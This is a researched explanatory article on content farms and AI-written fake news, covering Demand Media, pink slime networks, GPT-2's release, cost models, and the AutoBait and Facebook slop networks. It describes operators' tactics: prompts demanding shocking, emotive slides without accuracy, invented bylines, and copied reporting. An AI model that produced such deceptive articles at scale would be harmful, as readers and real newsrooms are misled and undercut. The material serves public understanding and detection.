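# Language Models, Content Farms and Fake News: Cheap Text and the Readers Who Must Judge It

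## Content farms, fake news and the arrival of fluent language models

A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract visits and advertising money. Content farms predate today's artificial intelligence, and for years they relied on low-paid freelancers or crude software. Language models, computer programs that write fluent text, made their material cheaper to produce. The models also led to AI content farms, sites that publish a lot of machine-written content without disclosing it and present it so that readers think journalists wrote it.

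Some of what such sites publish is false. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of those who spread it, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. If a propagandist invents a story and a reader passes it on in good faith, the propagandist is spreading disinformation but the reader is only spreading misinformation. People use "fake news" for both, usually to mean a false story presented as journalism.

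### Content farms with human writers

Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006, ran the best-known content farm of the period before language models. Its main site, eHow, published instructions for everyday tasks. The company found subjects with software that matched the most popular search terms with the keywords advertisers were paying for, as WNYC Studios explained in a radio report. Demand Media's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, lists the tests for a subject: whether people were looking for it, whether advertisers would value it, and whether the company could produce it cheaply enough.

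Demand Media, the largest content farm of its day, treated each article as a small investment. It calculated the internal rate of return on everything it published in a given quarter, meaning the yearly discount rate at which later advertising income, less running costs, equals the original outlay. For example, a hypothetical article that cost $15 and earned $5 a year for five years would return about 20 per cent a year. This approach favoured subjects that stay useful for a long time. The company avoided news because it considered event-driven articles, which go stale quickly, hard to sell to advertisers for enough to cover their cost.

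Nicholas Spangler, a reporter laid off by *The Miami Herald*, spent about forty hours writing for the company in July 2010 and described the work in Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010). The company published more than 5,000 new items a day, and on most days writers could choose from around 270,000 topics, which typically paid between $3 and $15. Spangler's first article, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours and earned $15. Spangler consulted no doctors, relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company, and judged the result "possibly wrong". After that Spangler chose easy subjects and did less research; a piece on lawnmower recalls took twenty minutes. Spangler earned $360 for the week. A faster writer, with some 7,000 published pieces, could make $60 an hour, so people who wrote quickly enough could earn a living wage, but the company paid nothing extra for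 checking.

Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), a blog post of 24 February, announced a new ranking method that noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of queries, at first only in the United States. The method lowered the ranking of sites that added little for users or copied from others, and raised sites with original reporting, research and analysis. Google named no targets, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) connected the change with the company's months-long effort against content farms such as eHow. By August the company was calling the method Panda, and its *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) announced the extension to languages other than English.

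Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, reported that Demand Media's referrals from search engines fell by 20 per cent and page views at its site eHow by 12 per cent. The company once had a backlog of 150,000 assignments, but in the autumn of 2011 freelancers saw about 500 a day, and sometimes as few as 150. According to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*, eHow's American visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. Panda's first version probably does not account for all of these losses, since Demand Media blamed a series of Google changes during 2011 and dated eHow's decline from the second quarter.

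Demand Media was so vulnerable because it depended on Google for much of its traffic and revenue. Its cheap text was worth little without a place in the search results. Search engines sent it about 39 per cent of its page views in 2011, most of them from Google, and Google's advertising and content deals brought in 33 per cent of its revenue.

### Spinning, stitching and templates

Other operators used software instead of writers. In article spinning, a program replaces words or phrases in an existing article with synonyms so that search engines will not recognise the result as a copy. *DSpin* (2014), a study of how to detect spinning, searched for spun text in article directories and in wikis that spammers had abused.

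The results were often absurd. Language Log's *Anatomy of a spambot* compares a newspaper's sentence about two congressional candidates with its spun version. The original predicted that their contest "will be bloody and fairly evenly matched considering the county machinery" on each side. In the copy, the contest "will be full of blood and sincerely uniformly suited", the party machinery has become "equipment", and "considering" has become "deliberation", a noun where the grammar needs a preposition. The software had a list of synonyms but no way to identify which sense of a word the sentence called for. Spun copies also had a weakness that other software could exploit, because words missing from the synonym list stayed the same and two copies of one article still shared them.

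A still older method avoided bad grammar by reusing whole sentences. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* describes a large number of spam pages, found on a handful of servers in Germany, that were stitched together from a big collection of well-formed German sentences. Any one sentence could pass inspection, but the same phrases recurred across many pages, and the paper's detection method is based on that repetition.

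Templates work better where the facts come in tables. A programmer writes a sentence with gaps, such as "Home prices in [town] rose by [number] per cent in [month]", and software fills the gaps from a database. Established news organisations use the technique for earthquakes, sports results and company earnings, and many of them tell readers so. Disreputable publishers use it for "pink slime" journalism. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Pink Slime* applies that label to material that imitates independent local news but is really meant to deliver partisan content or improve someone's reputation, without disclosing who writes, owns or pays for it. The name comes from the processed scrap meat mixed into hamburgers. A whistleblower first applied it to Journatic, a company that put fake bylines on local stories written by freelancers in the Philippines.

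Journatic's successor, Metric Media, became the centre of the largest such network. Bengani (2019), in *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories*, found at least 450 connected sites, each with thousands of automatically generated articles and a smaller number of reported ones. The network had grown to more than a thousand sites by August 2020, ahead of that year's presidential election, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2020).

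Template text is easy to recognise when many sites are compared, because a thousand sites repeat the same sentences with different town names, and most have no local reporting. A reader who sees only one article has less evidence to judge by. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed people Metric Media's sites, many had a good first impression, though they differed on whether to trust them. The centre also acknowledged that nobody knew much about the sites' readership or effects.

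Pink slime sites serve a different purpose from eHow, even where the pages look alike. A content farm exists to make money, which it earns when a visitor loads the advertisements, whether or not the visitor believes the text. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion in a target audience, and it can lose money for years and still satisfy its backers. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report from the AI company OpenAI, name both motives among people who might misuse the technology and add a third, the wish to cause chaos. Because the motives differ, cutting off advertising can close a content farm but has little effect on an operation with a political sponsor.

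### How a language model writes

The older methods all had drawbacks. Freelancers could write about anything but cost money for every article. Spinning was nearly free but produced gibberish, and templates produced clean sentences on only a few subjects. A language model avoids most of these problems because it writes new sentences on almost any subject.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, the unit in which such programs read and write, which is roughly three-quarters of an English word. In training, the program receives stretches of real text and estimates what comes next. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. To write, the program uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks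 one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random. One common setting, which Solaiman and colleagues describe, restricts the choice to the forty most likely tokens, and another controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely ones.

This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If the text so far is "The mayor resigned on", any day of the week would fit, and a model with no information about the mayor will still pick one. Models get a great deal right because they are more likely to produce true statements that the training text repeats often. They are less reliable on obscure or recent matters, but their grammar is just as good. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledges that the company's GPT-2 model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

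Later models make far fewer mistakes of that kind, because developers train them further to give accurate answers and many can look things up. But this accuracy is little protection against someone who deliberately asks for a false story, which a model can make as readable as a true one.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 made this a public question when OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. But even on subjects that its training text covered well, it wrote a reasonable sample only about half the time.

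OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Its list of feared misuses began with misleading news articles, followed by impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Debate began immediately, and some compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made faked pictures possible without ruining public life. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

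In May OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked members of the public to rate the credibility of articles generated by the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
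| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because the difference between the last two scores was small and because secrecy was losing its value. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. According to Solaiman and colleagues, its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. Nobody seemed to be sharing working code for this purpose.

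That is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and well-funded groups do not plan on public forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Nine months is also a short trial for a tool that still needed a person to sort good output from bad. The researchers expected the danger to grow once somebody offered a simple public interface to a more reliable model, but they could not tell when that would happen. OpenAI itself released ChatGPT, a far more capable model with a plain chat window, in November 2022.

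### What has to happen for cheap text to do harm

The fear that OpenAI voiced in 2019 depends on a chain of events. Text becomes cheap, so that people publish more of it. The text reaches readers. The readers do not notice what it is, or do not check what it tells them. Their beliefs change, or their trust in news does. For beliefs, a rough way to write this down is as a product:

effect on beliefs = articles published × readers per article × share of readers taken in × change in belief per reader taken in

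Because the terms multiply, a huge rise in one can have little effect if another is close to zero. If there are ten times as many articles but each has a tenth of the readers, the total stays the same.

Each link can fail separately, as the history above shows. Demand Media had plenty of cheap text but lost much of its audience when Google changed its rankings. Metric Media built more than a thousand sites, and its readership remains largely unknown. Readers' attention looks like a less reliable safeguard. In the Cornell research, some people spotted inaccuracies in GPT-2's articles but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and Sarah Constantin argued in a 2019 essay that people who skim miss such errors altogether. Even a reader who accepts a false article may think no differently afterwards, because it repeats what they already believed or concerns something that doesn't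 matter to them.

Content farms and fake news can do harm in two ways even when readers aren't fooled. A content farm takes advertising money that might have gone to a newspaper as soon as someone visits, even if the visitor sees through the article immediately. Trust can also fall because readers notice the fakes. OpenAI hoped that its slow release would give the public time to become a little more mistrustful of everything they read, but a reader who applies that mistrust evenly will also believe less of what is true.

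## What a machine-written article costs and how it earns money

The cost of machine-written text depends less on the price of the language model than on whether a person checks its output before publication. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated these costs for propagandists who post on social media. Content farms face the same costs but can avoid the largest, human review, by publishing text unchecked.

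### Writing a post or reviewing a draft

Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared two ways to produce a short post. An operator can pay people to write every post. Alternatively, it can use a human-machine team, in which a language model writes drafts and a person reads them, edits some lightly and keeps the usable ones. The team is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range | Midpoint |
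|---|---|---|---|
| w | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| α | how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| IC | inference cost, the price of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
| p | share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 1 | left open |

The right-hand side is the cost of one human post, an hour's wage divided by an hour's output. The left-hand side is the cost of one machine-drafted post. A reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus the inference cost. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the team needs 1/p drafts for every post.

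At the midpoints, a human post costs 5.47/15, or about $0.36. A draft costs 5.47/(6 × 15) + 0.01, or about $0.07. If half the drafts are usable, the team pays about $0.14 for each post, less than half the human price. The two methods cost the same when p, the share of drafts that are usable, is about 0.19.

Dividing both sides by w/L gives (1/α + IC × L/w)/p < 1. At the midpoints, the inference cost term is about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for 1/α. Dropping it leaves a simpler rule, α > 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, the reviewer has to go through four drafts for each post, and the model saves money when that takes less time than writing one post from scratch.

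Musser's own break-even point is somewhat higher, at p = 0.25. It is an average over 10,000 random draws from the ranges in the table, and the draws with slow reviewers raise it. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.12 to 0.51, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from α. The estimate of α also has the weakest basis, because Musser had to take it from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. The wages and output come from a few press reports on Russian operations, such as Cyber Front Z, whose staff had to write 200 comments a shift.

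Still, the result holds up fairly well with a mediocre model. Musser estimated that a model that gets three drafts in four right would save a campaign of ten million posts about $3 million, though the interval is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Wages make up most of the team's remaining costs. If inference were free, the cost per post at the midpoints would fall only from 14 cents to 12. Falling token prices therefore do little for an operator unless it stops paying reviewers, in which case they help a great deal.

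### An article that nobody checks

Musser's posts are about 40 tokens long, while a 1,000-word article takes about 1,330. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, its best model at the time, or 8 cents an article. Cohere, a competitor, charged $15 per million, or 2 cents an article. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4, or less than a third of a cent an article. Text of that quality has become much cheaper since, so 8 cents is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate of what a farm pays in 2026. A farm that has the model rewrite someone else's article also pays for the tokens it feeds in, which adds a few cents at most.

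Demand Media's freelancers, by comparison, typically got between $3 and $15. If a person on Musser's middle wage spends ten minutes checking a machine-written article, the check costs 91 cents, eleven times as much as generating the text at GPT-4's old price.

A content farm that skips human review removes the wage term from the inequality, leaving only the inference cost. It also raises p to nearly 1, because almost any fluent page is usable if it only has to carry advertisements. But Musser expected most propagandists to keep reviewers, since a campaign usually needs posts that are consistent and on message, and saw full automation as workable mainly where the aim is to distract people.

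In June 2024 a founder of 404 Media, a technology news site owned by its journalists, tested how little work an automatic news site takes by hiring a freelancer through the marketplace Fiverr to build one. *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI* describes the result. The freelancer charged $250, a year's hosting and the domain name cost $59.88, and a plug-in for the publishing software WordPress cost $42. Tax and service fees made up the rest. The founder spent less than an hour on the project. Two days later the site was running, and on 17 June it published 53 articles.

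The site did no reporting of its own. The plug-in collected new articles from 404 Media, Wired, Forbes, CNET and The Verge, and ChatGPT rewrote them. The founder found no factual errors in the well-written copies, but they sometimes mentioned what "the author" had discovered without naming the author or linking to the original. At 53 articles a day for a year, the purchase price comes to about 2 cents an article, not including OpenAI's charges for the text.

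Little of this technology was new. The company behind the plug-in had sold it since 2011, and earlier customers combined it with article spinners. ChatGPT replaced the spinners, and it writes good English. 404 Media found 471 freelancers on Fiverr under "automated news", some of whom charged as little as $10 for a site.

Some publishers keep one person in the process. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reports that one person, working with AI, produced most of the output of Quartz, a business news site, at more than 50 stories a day. That is under ten minutes per story in an eight-hour day. The arrangement resembles Musser's human-machine team, but leaves too little time for a thorough review.

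### Domains and purchased publications

A new domain costs a few dollars, but search engines and readers have no reason to trust it. Many operators therefore look for a domain that has been used before.

The cheapest source of traffic is a domain whose owner has let the registration lapse. A network that researchers named AutoBait used many of these. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) identified more than 200 of its sites, each presented as an independent lifestyle blog. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports that the old domains came with a history and some traffic, and that one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. The awards entry *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises a WIRED writer's reporting on an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran more than 2,000 such sites, including ones at the former addresses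 of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website.

Brown Brothers Media, owned by three Australian brothers who set up in Vietnam, bought publications that were still operating. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, dates the company to the early 2020s, when it had a handful of brands, several of them the brothers' own. As it automated more of its writing, it acquired more sites, from established news outlets to hobbyists' blogs.

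Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated the company for the technology magazine Futurism in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, and counted many thousands of machine-written articles a month across its sites. The company had earlier relied on gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and neighbouring countries, according to A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*. Former insiders said that it dismissed a large part of its writing staff in 2024. The founder of VegOut, one of its acquisitions, had run VegOut for about ten years and complained that the buyers had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

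Buying a publication costs more than buying a lapsed domain, but the buyer gets a place in search results and a name that readers may recognise. The buyer is paying in advance for visitors, and little of the expense has to do with producing text.

### Prompts and invented authors

AutoBait's operators left their prompts, the written instructions for the model, exposed in the code of their web pages. Nagornov and colleagues work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers protection against such sites, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious. But they published the prompts in full, so readers can judge the operation themselves.

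To make an article, the software filled in a prompt with a title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. The model then had to write a slideshow with a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words on each slide. The operators wanted the most shocking slides first and some fear, anger, shock or relief in each paragraph. Their sample headlines were about possible symptoms, such as "A mole with a funny shape". They did not ask for accuracy in the article prompt, though they did in a separate prompt for trivia quizzes.

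A second set of prompts produced the pictures, which had to look like casual phone photographs taken by ordinary people. One prompt ruled out anything that might seem AI-generated. The pictures cost more than the text. DoubleVerify estimated that a page cost under $2.25, based on articles of up to 56 slides and an image model that charged 4 cents a slide. Since 56 × 4 cents is $2.24, this estimate seems to cover only the images. The text of such a slideshow, some 3,400 words, would have cost about 27 cents even at GPT-4's 2023 price.

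Farms that imitate news need new stories, and they take most of them from real newsrooms. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has tracked these sites since early 2024, found articles translated from outlets such as Politico and Euronews and others that paraphrased journalists' work, according to Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Copying saves the farm the cost of reporting as well as writing, and the newsroom that paid for the reporting has to compete with copies of it.

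The article also needs a byline. Brown Brothers Media invented journalists and subject experts and gave them false credentials. Manach's signs of an AI content farm include authors who appear nowhere else on the web. Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* that a journalist dismissed by the company saw an AI "ghost" reporter take over the same byline. An invented expert costs nothing and removes one of the few clues a casual reader might use.

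### Visitors from Google

Machine-written articles earn nothing until people visit the sites that publish them. The site that 404 Media bought published 53 new articles a day but had almost no visitors.

Brown Brothers Media seems to have got most of its visitors from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, found its articles at the top of Google News' personalised "For You" tab, often several slight variations on one story under very long, emotional headlines. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, though outsiders cannot easily verify a site's traffic. If that is right, it had more than the American public broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as The Washington Post.

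Google gave the reporters only a generic comment before publication. Κοσμά (2026) reported in *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* that about two weeks after the exposé, the sites had disappeared from Google News, and even a search for their exact names no longer found them. By 30 September the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being, although its text was as cheap to make as before.

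In France, content farms mainly aim to appear in Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in the Google app and on Android devices. Google picks the articles based on users' past activity, so a farm can reach people who aren't searching for anything and have never heard of it, if the headline and picture make them tap. In an interview for *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), Manach described Discover as a "cash machine" that site owners hoped would bring in thousands a day. He believes that at least two owners have become millionaires.

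Alarming false stories do well in a feed of this kind. According to Manach, Discover recommended false reports that French banknotes would disappear from October 2025 and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Human journalists sometimes repeated the farms' stories, including one about a new annual inspection for cars over ten years old. Google replied that its spam systems keep the vast majority of such material out of Discover.

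Manach's count of these sites, most of them in French, has risen quickly.

| Date | Sites found |
|---|---|
| First count, 2024 | 70 |
| October 2024 | 250 |
| July 2025 | more than 4,000 |
| July 2026 | more than 15,000 |

Some of the increase comes from a bigger search, since Manach began alone and then worked with journalism students and reporters from the newspaper Libération. He keeps the full list secret so that the operators stay easier to track, which makes the total hard for others to check. But a rise from 70 to 15,000 is hard to explain by extra searching alone. Another plausible cause is that early adopters sold video tutorials in 2023 and 2024 on how to get into Discover with machine-written articles. By 2025 some operators were calling the French market overcrowded and looking abroad.

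Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, so a typical operator has dozens. When writing is nearly free, running one more site takes little extra work.

Some of these operators don't need readers because they sell backlinks, which are links placed on one site to raise another site's position in search results. The customer pays for the link, and the articles around it only have to make the site look like a real publication to a search engine.

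### Visitors from Facebook

Other farms find their readers on Facebook. A page posts a dramatic claim, often about a celebrity, an athlete or a politician, and links to a website that shows the full story among advertisements. The fact-checking organisation Lead Stories calls this "Viet Spam" in *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (2025) because people in Vietnam almost always manage the accounts. It notes that individual stories may never go viral, but thousands of them can still bring in significant advertising income.

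The most detailed account, *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026), traces a network of 340 pages aimed at Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe. The network published 355,296 posts from 2025 on, with a daily peak of 3,919 on 4 May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or roughly 270 each. That average is modest, but a few posts may have done much better, and some of the reactions may not come from real people.

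The researchers checked 5,894 posts on the pages about Canadian news and found 54 per cent false or unsupported. These posts typically added an invented quotation, statistic or scene to a real topic. The operators also reused stories as templates, swapping one public figure's name for another's, even when the politicians belonged to opposing parties. This suggests that the operators wanted clicks and had no political aim, although a reader who sees only one version might well take it for partisan propaganda.

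Other investigators have found similar networks. A Belgian and Dutch investigation found more than 750 pages that spread machine-written stories, according to Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026). The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a network with links to Cambodia that has more than 500 pages, with 2.8 million followers between them, and 39 websites that pose as American news outlets. This network earns money from hostility to immigrants and Muslims. Some of these networks may overlap, so adding up their page counts could count some pages twice.

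The news agency AFP links Vietnam's role to cheap labour and electricity, which supported a trade in fake clicks and followers long before language models. Labour still matters because somebody has to create pages, rename them and replace those that Facebook removes. Meta, Facebook's owner, took down 13 pages after AFP asked about them, but each of these networks has hundreds.

### How the advertising money reaches the farm

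Most of these sites earn money through programmatic advertising, the automated sale of advertising space. Advertisers often do not know which sites their advertisements appear on. When a visitor opens a page, the site's code offers each advertising space to an exchange, along with some information about the visitor. Advertisers' software bids for the space, and the winner's advertisement appears, all in a fraction of a second. The site owner gets a share of the price, which the industry usually quotes per thousand views.

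Advertisers mostly bid to reach a kind of person, such as a woman in Toronto who has been looking at cars. If she is reading an invented story about a hockey player, it may cost less to show her an advertisement there than on a newspaper's site. This is how reputable organisations end up funding content farms. Lavigne and colleagues found that Canadian companies and public-sector organisations had unwittingly helped to fund the Vietnamese network through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. Google's AdSense service also supplied the advertisements in Manach's French cases, so Google was both recommending the articles and selling the space beside them.

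AutoBait went furthest in designing its pages for this market. Its sites were made for advertising, meaning that they existed to show as many advertisements as possible to visitors, whom the operators of such sites have often paid for or lured from elsewhere. A slide could carry eight banners, and the advertisements refreshed every few seconds, so a visitor who paused over one picture generated new sales. DoubleVerify estimates that the network produced tens of millions of advertising views.

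### Breaking even

An estimate of how many visitors such a page needs to pay for itself can use the production cost of $2.25 and the eight banners per slide given in DoubleVerify's report. The other figures are assumptions for illustration: the visitor looks at 10 of the 56 slides, the site sells half of its banner spaces (a fill rate of 50 per cent), the owner earns $1 per thousand banner views, and the banners do not refresh.

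One visitor then produces 10 × 8 × 0.5 = 40 paid banner views, worth 4 cents. The page recovers its cost after 57 visitors.

An estimate from a search consultant gives a similar result. AJ Kohn, who also runs some sites on the side, told 404 Media that automatic blogs might earn $20 per thousand page views, or 2 cents a view. At that rate, a page that costs $2.25 needs 113 views to break even, and an 8-cent text article needs four. Kohn thought such a site could easily get 500,000 clicks before Google noticed it, which would bring in about $10,000. If Brown Brothers Media earned as much per view, its claimed 50 million monthly page views would bring in $1 million, but its real rate is unknown and could be far lower.

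These sums assume that visitors come free, but many farms have to pay for them, for example by buying cheap advertisements that lead to their pages. If each visitor earns the farm r and costs it a, and the page costs c to make, the profit from N visitors is N × (r − a) − c. With r at 4 cents and c at $2.25, the profit depends heavily on a. The values of a in the table are again assumptions.

| Cost of obtaining a visitor | Visitors needed to recover $2.25 | Profit from 100,000 visitors |
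|---|---|---|
| nothing | 57 | $3,998 |
| 3 cents | 225 | $998 |
| 5 cents | never breaks even | loss of $1,002 |

Once a page has an audience of this size, the cost of making it hardly matters. A freelancer's fee of $15 would reduce the profit in the first row by less than half of one per cent, whereas paying 3 cents for each visitor would remove three-quarters of it. At 5 cents, the page would lose money even if the text were free. Similarly, Musser notes that propagandists often spend more on maintaining a network of fake accounts than on the posts.

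Cheap text matters more when a farm doesn't yet know which page will succeed. Suppose a farm publishes 1,000 articles, one of them gets 50,000 visitors from Discover, and nobody reads the rest. At Kohn's rate, the successful article earns $1,000. If each article costs 8 cents, the farm spends $80 and makes a $920 profit. At $3 each, the lowest of Demand Media's usual fees, it would spend $3,000 and lose $2,000. Demand Media had to predict which subjects would attract readers before it paid a writer. A farm with a language model can publish everything and see which articles Google's or Facebook's ranking software promotes, which would explain why so many of these sites publish so much that hardly anyone reads.

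Because articles cost so little to produce, operators can also recover more easily from a ban. Kohn said that many such sites work only "for a very short amount of time", but that this can be long enough. According to Waugh, French operators whose sites had been exposed often moved to new addresses. They lose the old address's visitors and have to find new ones, but replacing the articles costs almost nothing.

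## How much of the web is written by machines

Content farms that publish everything and wait to see what succeeds produce many pages that nobody reads. Machine-written text has also spread well beyond the farms, to ordinary businesses, bloggers and newspapers. In 2022 a report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The main measurements since then range from 10 to 50 per cent.

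Most estimates rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of publicly accessible web pages about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI on 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. According to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, half of newly published English articles are mostly machine-written. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites and classified about a fifth as mostly machine-written.

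| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | new English articles | January to March 2026 | 50% |
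| He and Govindan | sites with enough English prose to judge | January to July 2026 | 21% |

### Old pages, new pages and edited pages

A snapshot of the web includes many pages published before ChatGPT's release, so the share found by Bestvater and colleagues rises from 10 to 35 per cent when they leave those pages out. The higher figure has a weaker basis because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns in its account of the method that these are not a random subset. The Center also notes that Dolezal and colleagues, who used a different archive, found machine-written or machine-assisted text on 35 per cent of new websites.

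Graphite reports a higher share partly because it looks only at articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract visitors. In its sample of 55,400, the machine-written share reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took this plateau as a sign that machines had not taken over as feared.

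Among all existing pages, however, the share is growing faster than before. Visokay and colleagues put the increase at 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and at 8.1 points a year since. If the share among new articles held steady at 50 per cent, the share among all pages would rise as new pages accumulated, but the rise should slow as the total approached 50. The acceleration therefore probably comes from something other than new articles, perhaps from shop pages and company sites, or from owners who use a model to rewrite old text, though neither study tests this.

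The studies also differ in what they count as machine text. Visokay et al. and Bestvater et al. include human text that a model has edited. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be machine text. He and Govindan try to exclude sites whose owners write the text themselves and have a model polish it.

Estimates also depend on the detection software. Visokay and colleagues tested two programs on essays and scientific texts, knowing how much of each a model had written. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of the texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34 per cent. Even among documents that were over three-quarters machine text, Binoculars missed more than half.

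### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Both programs are AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. All the figures above depend on such tools. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it catches. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts it correctly passes, and its false-positive rate is the share it wrongly flags, so the two add up to one.

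The flagged pages are a mixture of machine-written pages and human pages that the detector got wrong:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 12 per cent of pages and has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, so its false-positive rate is 2 per cent. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.12 − 0.02)/(0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10/0.58, or about 17 per cent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 172 are machine-written. The detector catches 103 of them and wrongly flags 17 of the 828 human pages, for a total of 120 flagged pages.

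The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity were 95 per cent, the same 12 per cent would mean that about 13 per cent of the pages were machine-written. If the specificity were 88 per cent, it would mean that none of them were.

This correction lowers Graphite's estimate only slightly, from 49.9 to 49.6 per cent. The agency tested three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release and on 6,000 unedited articles that it had generated with recent models. The average false positive and false negative rates were both below 2 per cent. But Graphite did not test machine drafts that a person had revised, and detectors may miss more of those.

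False positives are a bigger problem when machine text is rare. He and Govindan calculate that if 5 per cent of sites are machine-written, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of human sites will be wrong about one flagged site in six. Their method judges each site on 15 of its pages, so a mistake on one page matters less, and it mislabels only 0.12 per cent of human sites. They regard their result as a lower bound because Binoculars, the inexpensive detector they use, misses text from the newest models.

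### Testing a detector on old web pages

The formula needs error rates that hold for ordinary web pages, and a detector that does well on tidy essays may do much worse on pages full of menus and stock phrases. Visokay and colleagues addressed half of this problem, the false positive rate, by using 30 snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021 as control crawls. Hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text then, so they could treat nearly every flag as a false positive.

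The researchers had set Open Pangram to flag 1 per cent of the human texts in a test collection. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the old web pages in English and 28.5 per cent of those that combined English with another language. To check whether the old pages contained early machine text, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

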